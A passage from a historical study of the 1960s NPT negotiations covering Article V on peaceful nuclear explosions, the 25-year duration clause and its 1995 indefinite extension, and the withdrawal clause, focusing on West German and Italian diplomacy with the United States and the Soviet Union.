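West Germany did object to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, but only briefly. On 10 January 1967 Brandt told Ambassador McGhee that the ban would widen the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, but when he visited Washington four weeks later he showed little concern about it. Bonn had already left explosions off its list of requests to Moscow in its aide-memoire of 3 February.

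ACDA's history does not explain why Brandt's concern faded. He may have found the American offer sufficient. The subject also mattered little to West German industry, which was selling reactors and had few places at home to set off a nuclear charge. Some interest remained, and in the 1970s the West German engineer Friedrich Bassler planned to flood Egypt's Qattara Depression through a channel blasted with some 200 nuclear charges. Egypt never carried out the project.

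Italian diplomats accepted the American position early. In the summer of 1966, when the US delegation showed its allies the main points of Fisher's speech, the Italians reacted favourably, while the British disliked the timing and the Canadians expected the nonaligned states to object. In January 1967 Rusk and Foster told Fenoaltea that they could make special arrangements for explosion services, and ACDA's account mentions no Italian objection. Italy's formal amendment of October 1967 dealt only with the treaty's duration.

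Neither West Germany nor Italy can claim much credit for Article V. Fisher had made the basic offer five months before Brandt complained. Brandt's complaint may have encouraged the Americans to put the offer into the preamble, since Foster proposed such wording to Dobrynin the day after meeting Brandt. But several other non-nuclear countries felt much more strongly about the subject than West Germany did.

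### India and Brazil want the devices, Mexico the service

India and Brazil wanted the right to build the devices themselves. A country that relied on a foreign supplier would have to accept the supplier's timing, could lose the service after a political quarrel, and would never acquire the skills. West Germans made the same complaint about depending on others for reactor fuel, but no version of the NPT could satisfy India and Brazil, because a right to own civil devices would have made Article II meaningless.

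The Indian representative, V. C. Trivedi, told Foster in early 1967 that if the treaty denied these devices to non-nuclear countries, the nuclear powers should stop producing fissile material for weapons in return. Pakistan had accused India the previous summer of planning an underground test that it would describe as peaceful. India strongly denied this, and American officials had no evidence that it had decided on such a test.

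Brazil's dispute with the Americans also concerned the Latin American nuclear-free zone treaty, which opened for signature in February 1967. Brazilian diplomats read that treaty as permitting peaceful devices, while Mexico and the United States read it as prohibiting them. Foster told the Burmese representative that the United States would accept a peaceful device only if it could be distinguished from a weapon, which he said was impossible. Brazil still tried, unsuccessfully, to have the ban on peaceful devices removed from Articles I and II of the NPT.

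Mexico accepted the ban and tried to improve the compensation. The draft of August 1967 mentioned explosion services only in its preamble, which affirmed that the benefits should be available without discrimination and at a low charge. On 19 September the Mexican delegation proposed a separate article, under which countries would request and receive help with peaceful explosions through "appropriate international bodies". Switzerland, which had no seat in the ENDC, also asked for an article on the subject.

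### Two months of drafting

The American delegation disliked the precision of the Mexican text because it might rule out bilateral deals between a nuclear power and a customer, and might oblige the nuclear powers to do the excavation and engineering work as well as supply and fire the charge. But the Americans expected the nonaligned states to welcome the proposal, so they suggested a weaker article that would only commit the parties to negotiate a separate agreement. Roshchin agreed in early October that there should be an article.

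Washington objected to promising a negotiation and sent its own text on 5 October. Under this text, every party would undertake "to cooperate to insure" that the potential benefits of peaceful explosions reached the non-nuclear-weapon parties. Washington used the word "cooperate" to reassure the British, who did not expect to be able to provide explosion services themselves. The charge for the devices would be as low as possible and would exclude research and development.

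The rule on research costs mattered because most of the expense of a nuclear explosive comes from laboratories and tests. It also partly addressed Brandt's complaint about spin-off, because a non-nuclear state could use one product of the weapons programmes without paying for them.

The Soviet delegation replied that the nonaligned states would not accept an article that mentioned neither an international body nor a special agreement. On 14 October, Washington therefore added a sentence saying that parties could, if they wished, obtain the benefits through an international body in which the non-nuclear states had adequate representation. Since this route was optional, the wording left bilateral deals possible without mentioning them. The American delegation had orders to avoid any public reference to the bilateral option and to say nothing that would rule it out.

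American officials had practical reasons to keep the option of bilateral deals. Such a deal would not have to wait for an international body that did not yet exist, and it would leave the supplier free to choose its projects. An international body offered Mexico some protection against that freedom. According to ACDA's history, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran Plowshare, approved the text only on the understanding that the article would not restrict its experiments or civil explosions inside the United States.

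Moscow then made the bilateral route explicit in its version of 18 November, under which non-nuclear-weapon parties could obtain the benefits "on a bilateral basis or through an appropriate international body". But the sentence placed both routes under a "special agreement or agreements", so a reader might conclude that even a bilateral deal had to wait for a multilateral one. Washington sent two redrafts that separated the routes. It also wanted to avoid implying that countries outside the treaty would receive the service.

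On 26 November Roshchin told Foster that he saw "no difference at all" between the versions, but he could not accept a redraft without consulting Moscow. Foster accepted the Soviet text because of this assurance and asked that the ENDC's record confirm the American reading. The Co-Chairmen had intended to present the article four days later. Moscow held back all the amendments until the two sides had settled the safeguards article, so the text first appeared in the draft of 18 January 1968.

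### What the article promises

The final wording, which the General Assembly approved in June 1968, is firmer than the November text. Parties now undertake "to take appropriate measures to ensure" access, where earlier they had only promised to cooperate. Non-nuclear-weapon parties "shall be able to obtain" the benefits through an international body, where the November text used "may". The article also requires negotiations on the subject, which Washington had refused to promise in October. The bilateral route has its own sentence at the end, which removes the ambiguity that had worried the Americans.

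| Element of Article V | What it gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate measures" by each party | A duty on all parties to make access possible | Which measures count; no state has to carry out a particular explosion |
| "Potential benefits from any peaceful applications" | Access to the results, such as a channel or a storage cavity | Whether any useful application exists |
| International observation and procedures | A check that the explosion serves a civil purpose | Who observes, and under what rules |
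| Non-discriminatory basis | Protection against a supplier that favours its friends | Access for states outside the treaty |
| Lowest possible charge, without research and development | No bill for the weapons laboratories | The actual price, and the cost of drilling and construction |
| International body and special agreement | A share for non-nuclear states in running the service | Which body, and the terms of the agreement |
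| Negotiations as soon as possible after entry into force | A duty to start talks | A date for finishing them |
| Bilateral agreements | A route that does not depend on the international body | Whether a supplier agrees to a given project |

Article V is more specific than Article IV, which sets no standard for the price of reactors or fuel. But Article V promises only "potential" benefits, so the nuclear powers could comply fully without providing anything if nuclear explosions never became useful.

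### A service nobody ordered

In July 1969, before the treaty entered into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that the agency was competent to observe peaceful explosions. The Swedish representative, Alva Myrdal, preferred a separate United Nations body that would license each explosion, while the Soviet Union insisted on the IAEA. The Board approved guidelines for observers in June 1972 and set up a unit in September 1974 to study the technical, economic and legal questions. In 1975 the first NPT review conference endorsed the IAEA for the role. The parties never concluded the special agreement that Article V calls for.

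The technology was already failing in the United States. Plowshare carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. Three of them, in New Mexico and Colorado, released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility bought it. In 1970 an American commission on the second Panama canal recommended conventional digging. Timerbaev attributes the end of the programme in 1973 to ecological objections and poor economic prospects. He cites Gerald Johnson, who had directed the work at the Livermore weapons laboratory and came to believe such devices had no practical economic use in the United States.

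The Soviet programme was much larger, with 124 explosions between 1965 and 1988 by Timerbaev's count. Engineers used them to seal blown-out gas wells, to create storage cavities in salt and to send shock waves through the ground for geological surveys. They also planned to divert northern rivers and carried out a trial near Perm, but gave up the plan because the fallout would have crossed the Soviet border, in breach of the 1963 test ban.

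The Soviet figures suggest that civil explosions had some use. But the Soviet state ran both the weapons laboratories and the gas industry, so its planners did not have to show that a nuclear charge was cheaper than the alternative on an open market. They also faced far less public opposition than an American company did. Neither programme attracted a foreign customer under the NPT. Timerbaev writes that no state ever officially requested an explosion service, mainly because of the danger of contamination and the lack of a convincing need.

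India built its own nuclear device and set it off underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, calling the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had refused to sign the NPT and so did not violate it, but other governments reacted much as Fisher had predicted in 1966, treating India as a country that could now make nuclear weapons. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting states began meeting in London to tighten their rules on nuclear sales.

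The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that allows a future review conference to consider the question. Any change would need consensus and then an amendment. Although the treaty has not entered into force, the parties to the NPT agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it, which leaves the article with almost no practical content.

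Article V gave non-nuclear states some protection in case the technology succeeded, which nobody could rule out in 1967. They would then have had a claim to it on better terms than a commercial supplier was likely to offer. The article also made it harder for a party to argue that it needed its own device. But it committed the nuclear powers to very little, because they had to provide the service only if it proved useful, and they would largely judge that themselves. It also failed to persuade Brazil and India, which had argued hardest for their own devices, to join the NPT. Brazil stayed out until 1998, and India has never joined.

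The American fuel letters of April 1967, by contrast, concerned a product that West German and Italian power stations needed every year. If a supplier had broken such a promise, its customers would have complained immediately. No one depended on nuclear excavation, so no government had a reason to press for the special agreement or to notice its absence. Brandt was right to concentrate his effort in Washington on reactors and research.

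## How did a treaty meant to last for ever come to require a decision after 25 years?

The promises in Articles IV, V and VI depended on what the nuclear-weapon states would do in later decades. A government that joined therefore had to consider how long it would be bound if those states disappointed it. The American and Soviet drafts of 1965 would have bound it for ever, and the joint draft of August 1967 still provided for "unlimited duration". Article X.2 of the final treaty instead requires a conference 25 years after entry into force, at which a majority of the parties decides whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Italy and West Germany had pressed for a time limit, but they had wanted each country to decide for itself whether to continue when the limit expired.

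The supreme-interests clause already let a party leave at any time on three months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. The dispute about duration was about whether a party should also have the right to leave without such an emergency.

### Temporary promises in 1965 and 1966

Italy was already interested in a temporary commitment before it received the draft in December 1966. In the summer of 1965 Fanfani suggested in Geneva that countries without nuclear weapons renounce them for a limited period, and in September the Italian delegation submitted a draft declaration. According to Timerbaev, Fanfani intended this moratorium to put pressure on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Rusk supported it as a temporary measure, and Ludwig Erhard, then the West German chancellor, supported it strongly. The nonaligned members of the ENDC objected that only the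 non-nuclear countries would take on duties, and the plan was never adopted.

On 25 August 1966 the American negotiator Fisher suggested in a telegram from Geneva that the treaty itself remain in force for five or ten years, with a conference in the last six months to decide whether to renew it. He argued that this would reassure near-nuclear states that feared giving up nuclear weapons for ever, and would make the treaty more acceptable to West Germany. Washington did not act on the idea, but the telegram shows that at least one senior American negotiator had recognised the objection to permanence before the allies saw the new draft.

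That draft had no expiry date. It provided for one conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was working. The Americans had included a review conference in their 1965 draft because many governments wanted the treaty to lead to cuts in nuclear arsenals. According to ACDA's summary volume, Soviet negotiators at first saw no need for a conference but then accepted it in exchange for a concession on amendments. They still worried that it might weaken the treaty's basic obligations.

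### Five years and "eight-month pregnancies"

On 7 February 1967 Fenoaltea gave Rusk and Foster a draft article that would allow non-nuclear parties to withdraw after the review conference if there had been no progress on disarmament. Japan had also suggested a five-year limit. Rusk asked whether Italy wished to reserve the right to become a nuclear power after five years. Fenoaltea denied this and said Italy wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force.

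Foster answered that the Soviet Union would never accept a five-year treaty. Rusk added that such a treaty would lead to "eight-month pregnancies" and new nuclear powers, since no near-nuclear country could be sure what the others would do. He meant that a state which knew when it could leave might complete most of its preparations beforehand and then need only a short time to finish a bomb once it was free to do so.

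A week later Washington put the argument to Rome in writing. According to ACDA's history, the Americans warned that some non-nuclear countries might conclude they had to leave the treaty and compete for nuclear weapons to protect themselves. They advised Italy to rely on the supreme-interests clause instead, and hoped it would never have to invoke it.

The Italian embassy nevertheless came back with three possible wordings, all of which used the five-year review conference:

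- A state that raised no objection after the conference would count as having confirmed its membership.
- The treaty would have unlimited duration only for parties that tacitly confirmed their membership. Any other party could give notice within six months of the conference and leave three months later.
- A party could leave by the same procedure if it judged that the treaty's provisions, or the purposes of its preamble, remained unfulfilled.

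Only the last version required a reason, and the departing state would have been the sole judge of it.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) sets out the American reply, which the agency's Robert Kranich handed to Rinaldo Petrignani, a counsellor at the Italian embassy, on 5 July. The Americans objected that all three wordings would in effect create a five-year treaty. If several parties left early, the others would have to negotiate a new treaty, and by the time they succeeded there might be more nuclear powers. Some parties would also prepare for weapons while the treaty was still in force, and others might then feel they had to do the same, even if they would have preferred to stay.

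Petrignani thought safeguards would prevent such preparations. Kranich explained that they could not, because the treaty prohibited manufacturing weapons but not preparing to do so. A party could legally run power reactors and stockpile plutonium. Inspectors would verify that the plutonium was still there, but they would have nothing to report until someone diverted it. Petrignani said he had not quite understood the "eight months pregnant" argument until then.

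The argument was convincing for a term as short as five years. The Americans estimated that West Germany needed only two years to obtain the material for a bomb, so it could easily have prepared between joining and leaving. The argument applied less clearly to a treaty of 15 or 20 years, and the Italians now began to ask for longer terms.

### From 15 years to 25

On 22 August 1967, two days before the Co-Chairmen submitted their draft, ACDA recorded a new Italian request, made by Ambassador Ortona, that the treaty last 15 years, subject to renewal. Ortona told Rusk that if the non-nuclear countries bound themselves for ever, they would appear to rank politically below the nuclear powers. Rusk, going by his talks with Gromyko in June, replied that Moscow would probably not accept less than 25 years. The figure of 25 years thus entered the negotiation as an American estimate of the shortest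 term the Soviet Union would accept.

In September the Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, said that the treaty should run for 20 years. This had a precedent in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, to which Italy, West Germany and the United States all belonged. Its members may leave on one year's notice once it has been in force for 20 years.

West Germany pursued the same aim separately. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Telegram 50379 to US Embassy Bonn, 'NPT'* (1967) reports a meeting on 6 October at which von Lilienfeld gave a list of wishes to Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official. The list included limited duration, assurances against Soviet blackmail and acceptable wording on safeguards. Rostow answered that the United States was not inflexible about duration and would not object if other countries raised the matter in Geneva, but preferred not to sponsor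 an amendment itself. Timerbaev reports that Brandt wrote to Rusk the same month, proposing that the treaty come up for renewal after five years.

Many delegates in Geneva believed that Italy was speaking for West Germany. The two governments probably coordinated, since they raised the same demand within weeks of each other and Rostow had just suggested that someone else introduce it. But Italy had its own reasons and had been asking for a temporary commitment since 1965. It also had support from outside the alliance. In November, Switzerland stated in a memorandum that it was difficult to accept an indefinite treaty in a field that changed as fast and unpredictably as nuclear science.

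The Soviet government had hardly considered the question. On 4 October Dobrynin told Foster that Moscow had not given it serious thought.

### Caracciolo's amendment

Italy made its formal proposal on 24 October 1967. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) shows that Caracciolo began by saying that the Italian Senate had voted the previous Thursday for the government's two aims of concluding a treaty and improving the text. The improvements included more flexibility on duration, amendments and withdrawal.

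Caracciolo mainly argued that permanence would weaken the treaty. "It is not the lot of man to pledge eternity," he told the committee. He said that few treaties had survived even one generation, apart from those that set up institutions. Future generations would live with very different technology, and a treaty that confined them in an "iron corset" they could not adjust might burst. He preferred a steel corset, which would last longer because it could bend. He added that some countries might face constitutional difficulties if they signed a treaty without a time limit.

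Supporters of unlimited duration had argued that non-nuclear countries would never become truly committed to disarmament if the treaty was always close to expiring. Caracciolo accepted that a treaty could be too short but thought unlimited duration had equally serious drawbacks, because the treaty would lose its credibility.

Caracciolo's amendment gave the treaty a duration of "X years". It would then renew automatically for every party that had not given notice, six months before expiry, that it intended to leave. He left the number blank so that other delegations could comment, but said it should not exceed the usual length of treaties that do not create institutions. He called the proposal a compromise. The treaty would remain in force for the parties that were content with it, and a dissatisfied party could leave without breaking it up.

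The text did not specify how long each renewal would last. On 23 November the Italian delegation submitted a new version, under which the treaty would renew itself for the same period each time. If X was 15, a party could leave after 15 years, 30 years and so on.

### Would an expiry date have weakened the treaty?

The Italian case for a time limit rested partly on the treaty's inequality. Non-nuclear states would give up nuclear weapons on the day the treaty took effect, while the nuclear powers would only promise to negotiate about theirs. A time limit would let the non-nuclear states withhold renewal if the negotiations failed, so the nuclear powers would have to show some progress before each renewal or risk losing members. ACDA's summary volume records a strong feeling among Germans, Japanese and Italians that they should not have to join a treaty of unlimited duration unless nuclear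 disarmament made progress.

This pressure would have come mainly from countries that could build a bomb. Washington and Moscow would have seen a West German withdrawal as a crisis, but would not have worried if a state without reactors had left. The threat to leave was useful to Bonn and Rome, and alarming to the Americans, because West Germany and Italy had the ability to build a bomb.

A longer period would have postponed the problem of preparation without removing it. Twenty years into a 25-year treaty, a near-nuclear state would have been five years from being free to leave, just as it would have been on the first day under Fenoaltea's proposal. With Italy's automatic renewals, the problem would have returned towards the end of every period.

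However, a permanent treaty did not prevent preparation either. A party could still stockpile plutonium under safeguards and then withdraw under the supreme-interests clause, which requires only three months' notice. The American argument therefore depended on what else a fixed date would do. It would have made leaving respectable, since a departing state would not have had to claim an emergency. It would also have made all near-nuclear states suspicious of one another at the same time, because they would all have become free to leave on the same day. These were good reasons to avoid a short term or frequent renewals, but weaker objections to a single opportunity to leave after 25 years, which American negotiators eventually offered Moscow.

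### Four rules for the end of the period

Three days before Caracciolo spoke, the US delegation in Geneva had sent Washington two possible clauses, both with a period of 25 years. Under one, a review conference would vote on whether parties had the right to denounce the treaty. The delegation expected that a majority would almost certainly refuse if the treaty was working well. It also expected the Germans and Italians to object that this was not a real right to leave, since no government could use it alone.

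Under the other clause, which this report calls individual exit, each party would have a real right to leave after 25 years but would have to take the discussion at the conference into account when deciding. The delegation thought this would win support in West Germany, Italy and possibly Japan, and would still contain proliferation for as long as anyone could reasonably foresee.

An invented example shows how these two clauses differ from the Italian amendment and the final Article X.2. Suppose the treaty has 100 parties when the period ends, and 30 of them want to leave. Every state votes and acts according to its wishes, and none of the 30 can claim an emergency under the supreme-interests clause. Italy's X is 25, so that all the rules apply at the same time.

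| Rule | What happens after 25 years | Who decides about leaving | Result for the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian amendment | Treaty renews itself for every party that has not given six months' notice | Each party | All 30 may leave |
| Release by majority | Conference votes on whether parties may denounce the treaty | Majority of parties | None may leave |
| Individual exit | Conference meets, then each party may denounce the treaty | Each party | All 30 may leave |
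| Article X.2 | Conference extends the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods | Nobody, because leaving is not among the options | None may leave |

The Italian amendment and individual exit give the same result here, but the order of events differs. Under the Italian rule, every party must give notice before the same deadline. The 70 satisfied states might learn only after the deadline that a neighbour was leaving, so a nervous government might give notice as a precaution. With individual exit, the conference comes before governments decide whether to leave, so the satisfied states could offer concessions and every government would know more about its neighbours' intentions. This partly answered Rusk's objection that no near-nuclear country could be sure what the others would do.

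Release by majority and Article X.2 also seem alike until 51 of the 100 parties are dissatisfied. Release by majority would then allow all 100 to leave, whereas under Article X.2 the 51 could only choose a short extension, such as five years, and would have to remain in the treaty for that time. Article X.2 is therefore even stricter than the clause American diplomats had expected West Germany and Italy to dismiss.

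### Washington offers an individual right to leave

On the day Caracciolo introduced his amendment, members of the Soviet delegation told Samuel De Palma of ACDA that they personally saw some merit in a decision on extension after a suitably long time. They thought no period shorter than 25 years was worth considering, and that even then a state wishing to leave should have to use the supreme-interests clause. Their comments already contained the main elements of Article X.2.

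American officials disagreed about how far to support the Italians. On 9 November the State Department's European bureau advised Rusk to tell Ortona that the United States would support a duration clause in principle. ACDA wanted to wait, because it feared the allies would use the issue to delay the treaty and that the General Assembly might start to amend the text. According to ACDA's history, Rusk had apparently misunderstood the timetable when he met Ortona. He suggested settling duration after the General Assembly had seen the draft. Ortona objected that Italy did not want the Co-Chairmen to accept other amendments first and leave this one out. Rusk then told him that the United States was committed to looking seriously at duration.

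The delegation in Geneva expected the Soviet answer to depend on whether Moscow believed it needed a time limit to get West Germany into the treaty, and on how hard Washington was prepared to press. It recommended proposing individual exit first, since the Soviets would probably prefer release by majority. The US mission to NATO agreed, but because of the safeguards article, which was still unresolved. The mission feared that the United States might protect allied interests in that article less well than it had hoped, and a concession on duration would give the Germans and Italians something in return.

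On 2 December Foster proposed to Roshchin that each country be allowed to leave the treaty individually. He said this would win the treaty much support without making it unstable. Afterwards Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation who later wrote memoirs, asked two American delegates what would happen if the conference could not reach a decision, and when the six-month period for denouncing the treaty would begin. The Americans thought that a deadlock was very unlikely and that the six months would run from the end of the conference. Their delegation then recommended telling the Soviets that the treaty would continue until the conference decided. On 15 December Roshchin worried that other countries would ask for shorter periods as soon as someone mentioned 25 years. Foster replied that the United States and the Soviet Union could refuse.

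### Moscow removes two sentences

The Soviet reply came in mid-January 1968, just before the ENDC reconvened. According to the continuation of ACDA's history, which the U.S. Department of State released in 2018, the Soviets edited the American draft. They kept the conference after 25 years and its power to extend the treaty, but deleted the two sentences that gave each party an explicit right to denounce the treaty afterwards. This left the decision to a majority of the parties, and the treaty would bind the minority as well.

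Fisher objected that a state wishing to leave after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the supreme-interests clause. He argued that governments would dilute the clause's meaning if they used it merely because they were dissatisfied. Roshchin answered that the same article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it. This hardly answered Fisher's objection, because the supreme-interests clause requires extraordinary events, which the deleted sentences had not.

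The Americans gave way because of the timetable. The Soviets had just accepted the American wording on safeguards, which had held up the treaty for a year, and the General Assembly had asked for a full report by 15 March. Fisher thought that Moscow would not change its mind about duration in the two days before the session opened. He could have submitted a draft without a new duration clause, but he recommended including the Soviet version and reserving the right to propose changes. Washington agreed, and the Co-Chairmen submitted the complete draft on 18 January, with a duration clause that did not change again.

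In a working paper of 20 February, Italy again tried to restore the individual right to withdraw that Moscow had deleted, proposing that all parties have this right every 25 years. It accepted the superpowers' figure, which was ten years longer than Ortona had wanted. Spain asked for 20 years. West Germany sent governments a memorandum on 6 March that called for stronger wording on disarmament and for regular review conferences, but ACDA's account of it mentions no request about duration. None of this changed the clause. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a note written for French embassies in April, described the January draft as a fait accompli. The description referred mainly to safeguards, but it also fits duration.

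West Germany and Italy deserve much of the credit for the fact that the treaty required a decision after 25 years, though Moscow was responsible for giving that decision to the majority. In August 1967 both superpowers were proposing a treaty of unlimited duration. The Americans reconsidered because the Italians and West Germans kept complaining, and according to ACDA's history they chose to let parties leave individually to win those two countries over. Timerbaev writes that the Italian proposals had no influence on the Co-Chairmen. That is true of the clause's wording, which gives individual parties none of the freedom Caracciolo had asked for, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why the clause exists. Timerbaev himself attributes the earlier American discussion of a time limit to West German and Italian views.

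### Review conferences as a substitute

American officials resisted a short treaty but offered the allies regular opportunities to complain. Japan had proposed a review conference every five years, and in October 1967 Foster recommended this to Dobrynin as a substitute for limited duration. He later argued that periodic reviews could remove incentives to withdraw. A dissatisfied government might stay if it knew that the nuclear powers would soon have to publicly account for their conduct.

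In January 1967 West Germany objected to even a single review conference because East Germany, which it did not recognise, might attend. The American ambassador in Bonn suggested either dropping the provision, making the conference optional or holding separate meetings in three capitals. By March 1968 the West German government wanted conferences to be held automatically every five years and to examine the preamble, with its statements on disarmament, as well as the articles. Italy also asked for automatic conferences every five years.

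The Soviet Union resisted periodic reviews, which its negotiators said in November 1967 would contradict the idea of unlimited duration. In January Roshchin was willing to consider further conferences if the nuclear powers had a veto over calling them. De Palma remarked that this would look to the non-nuclear states like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The Soviets then suggested requiring a two-thirds majority. On 10 March they accepted a Swedish amendment, under which a majority of the parties could call a further conference at intervals of five years. They also accepted a British amendment that extended the review to the purposes of the preamble, which Italy had supported in October. But Roshchin had no instructions on an American proposal for a preparatory commission, and the proposal did not enter the treaty.

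The parties have held a review conference roughly every five years since 1975. The conferences gave non-nuclear states a place to criticise the slow pace of disarmament, but no power to change their own obligations or to leave. The 1980 and 1990 conferences ended without an agreed final document because of disputes over disarmament, especially nuclear testing. The conferences were therefore a weak substitute for a fixed term. A nuclear power that ignored the criticism risked embarrassment, whereas under the Italian amendment it would have risked other states leaving the treaty.

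### The decision of 1995

The treaty entered into force in March 1970, so the decision was due in 1995. The conference opened in New York on 17 April under the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, and 175 of the 178 parties took part. Article X.2 requires a majority of all parties, not just of those present, so 90 states had to agree.

The parties could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period or for several. Timerbaev points out that the clause did not allow them to end it immediately. Specialists argued over what the fixed-period options meant. The treaty would probably have expired after a single fixed period, but if there were several, it was unclear whether the parties could vote again between them.

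Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for successive 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. This resembled Caracciolo's automatic renewal, except that the majority's decision would have bound every state. The proposal's supporters argued, much as Italy had in 1967, that the nuclear powers would do more to disarm if they periodically had to win an extension.

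Germany and Italy had changed position and now supported extending the treaty indefinitely. In July 1994, while Germany held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, the member states jointly committed to working for an indefinite and unconditional extension. Both countries then co-sponsored a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, which attracted more than 100 co-sponsors, already more than the required majority.

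The outcome was therefore clear in advance. On 11 May the conference adopted, without a vote, a decision stating that the treaty would remain in force indefinitely because a majority supported indefinite extension. This spared the opponents a recorded defeat, although Malaysia and several Arab states expressed reservations afterwards.

The majority still had to make concessions, because simply outvoting a large minority would have damaged the treaty. The conference adopted a set of principles that included completing a comprehensive test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. It also decided to keep holding review conferences every five years, with a preparatory committee meeting in each of the three years before. West Germany and Italy had asked for automatic reviews in 1968, and the Americans had wanted a preparatory body. The parties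 obtained both in 1995, when they gave up any further vote on the treaty's duration. Article X.2 provides for only one such decision, so since then a party wanting to leave has had to rely on the supreme-interests clause.

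## What right to leave did the treaty give, and how did Bonn and Rome read it?

The supreme-interests clause predates the allied campaign for a time limit. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the formula for the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and both superpowers used it in their non-proliferation drafts of 1965, more than a year before Bonn and Rome received the new draft. West Germany and Italy therefore never had to ask for a right to withdraw. Italy wanted an additional right to leave without an emergency, and West Germany wanted to know which emergencies would count.

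### A clause borrowed from the test ban

In 1963 the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, wanted a withdrawal clause in the test ban treaty in case a country outside it, above all China, began testing. Soviet negotiators objected that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The compromise gave each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", which reflected the Soviet view that the right already existed. Harriman got a written clause that let a party leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests.

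The formula suited a non-proliferation treaty, because a government that gave up nuclear weapons might later see a neighbour acquire them. By August 1967 the superpowers had added a requirement that a departing state also notify the United Nations Security Council and name the events that led to its decision. According to the second part of ACDA's history, released by the U.S. Department of State, the Co-Chairmen carried this clause into Article X of the January 1968 draft.

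### What Article X.1 requires

Each state judges for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal exist, because the treaty lets it leave "if it decides" that they do. The other parties and the IAEA can accuse it of acting in bad faith, but they have no veto. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a nearly identical clause, over Russian objections.

The events must be extraordinary and relate to the treaty's subject matter. A rival's first nuclear test would clearly qualify, unlike a trade dispute. The loss of an ally is harder to classify. The NPT does not mention alliances, but a state may have given up nuclear weapons only because an ally's weapons protected it.

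During the three months of notice, the state remains bound by all its obligations, including inspections, so other governments have some time to persuade it to stay. After that the inspections largely end, because a non-nuclear-weapon state's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

A state must give reasons for withdrawing, but this does not make withdrawal depend on the Security Council's consent. When the Council receives the notice, it can consider whether there is a threat to peace and, if it finds one, impose sanctions under the UN Charter.

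Under the American interpretations of February 1967, the treaty would no longer control the use of NATO's nuclear weapons once the allies had decided to go to war. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history reports that Foster told the Japanese ambassador that "all bets would be off" if a nuclear power supported an armed attack that made the use of nuclear weapons imminent. A state defending itself against such an attack would not have to wait three months. West German officials worried more about a threat that stopped short of war.

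### Bonn asks to leave at once

Knappstein's list of 8 March 1967 included a right to withdraw immediately for any state facing "nuclear blackmail", meaning a nuclear power's threat to use its weapons unless it got its way. He also wanted parties to be able to leave if they objected to an amendment. Fisher answered that the existing clause already covered unacceptable amendments and that the "cooling off period" should stay. According to ACDA's history, Washington refused later that month to broaden the grounds for withdrawal or drop the three months' notice. Grewe repeated the request in NATO's council on 4 April, again without success.

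An immediate exit would have been of limited use to West Germany in a crisis, because it would still have had to build a bomb. It also could not have borrowed one from the United States, which promised in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to any state, inside or outside the treaty. The request made more sense as a warning to Moscow that West Germany might take back its renunciation of nuclear weapons if it were blackmailed.

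The Americans themselves suggested that the withdrawal clause could be used broadly. According to Knappstein, Rusk told him in January 1967 that the review and withdrawal provisions could help solve the problem of European unification. Washington held that a fully federated Europe could inherit French or British nuclear weapons, but that a looser defence community could not own any. Rusk's suggestion implied that states that wanted to form such a community could leave the treaty first. In February Schnippenkötter asked Foster about the same possibility. Withdrawal for this purpose fits the wording of the clause poorly, because governments that chose to unite could hardly describe their own decision as an extraordinary event that had endangered them.

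Bonn raised withdrawal again after the complete draft appeared in January 1968. The West German defence council decided to complain to Washington about the treaty's "inflexibility", and Schnippenkötter listed withdrawal among the articles that needed more flexibility. ACDA's acting director, Archibald Alexander, advised Rusk that the Germans themselves were probably unclear about what the word meant and were using it to cover further demands. Schnippenkötter seems to have had little hope of changing the withdrawal clause, since he agreed with De Palma that periodic review offered the best chance.

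### Washington's answer to Rome

American officials used the withdrawal clause to argue that Italy did not need a time limit. They gave Japan the same answer in March 1967, when Fisher told its ambassador that Washington opposed a fixed term but that the treaty allowed withdrawal. But in early April the Italian chargé d'affaires in Washington complained that the revised draft still left out several "essential" Italian suggestions, among them a right to withdraw after the review conference and a solution in case key countries stayed out.

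Italian officials called this second concern the "Albanian problem". When Foster visited Rome in March, they pointed out that France and Albania would not sign and that Spain, Switzerland and Egypt might not either, which would leave Italy more or less surrounded by countries outside the treaty. A month earlier Washington had told them that it saw no reason to expect any neighbour except Albania to refuse. Washington was evidently not counting France, which had already told NATO's council that it would not sign.

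The supreme-interests clause was a weak answer to this worry. If Spain had stayed out and later built a bomb, Italy could have left. But Spain's absence would have been known when Italy ratified, so Italy could hardly have called it an extraordinary event afterwards. Foster therefore, more practically, advised Italy to postpone ratification until the countries that worried it most had ratified. Rusk had similarly told Fenoaltea in January that Italy could reserve its position at signature until other important states had joined.

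Italy ratified the treaty in May 1975, more than six years after signing it, but it had not waited for these five neighbours, none of which was yet a party. Switzerland joined in 1977, Egypt in 1981, Spain in 1987, Albania in 1990 and France in 1992. Apparently, either the Albanian problem was less serious than the Italians had made it sound, or they decided that staying outside the treaty would be worse.

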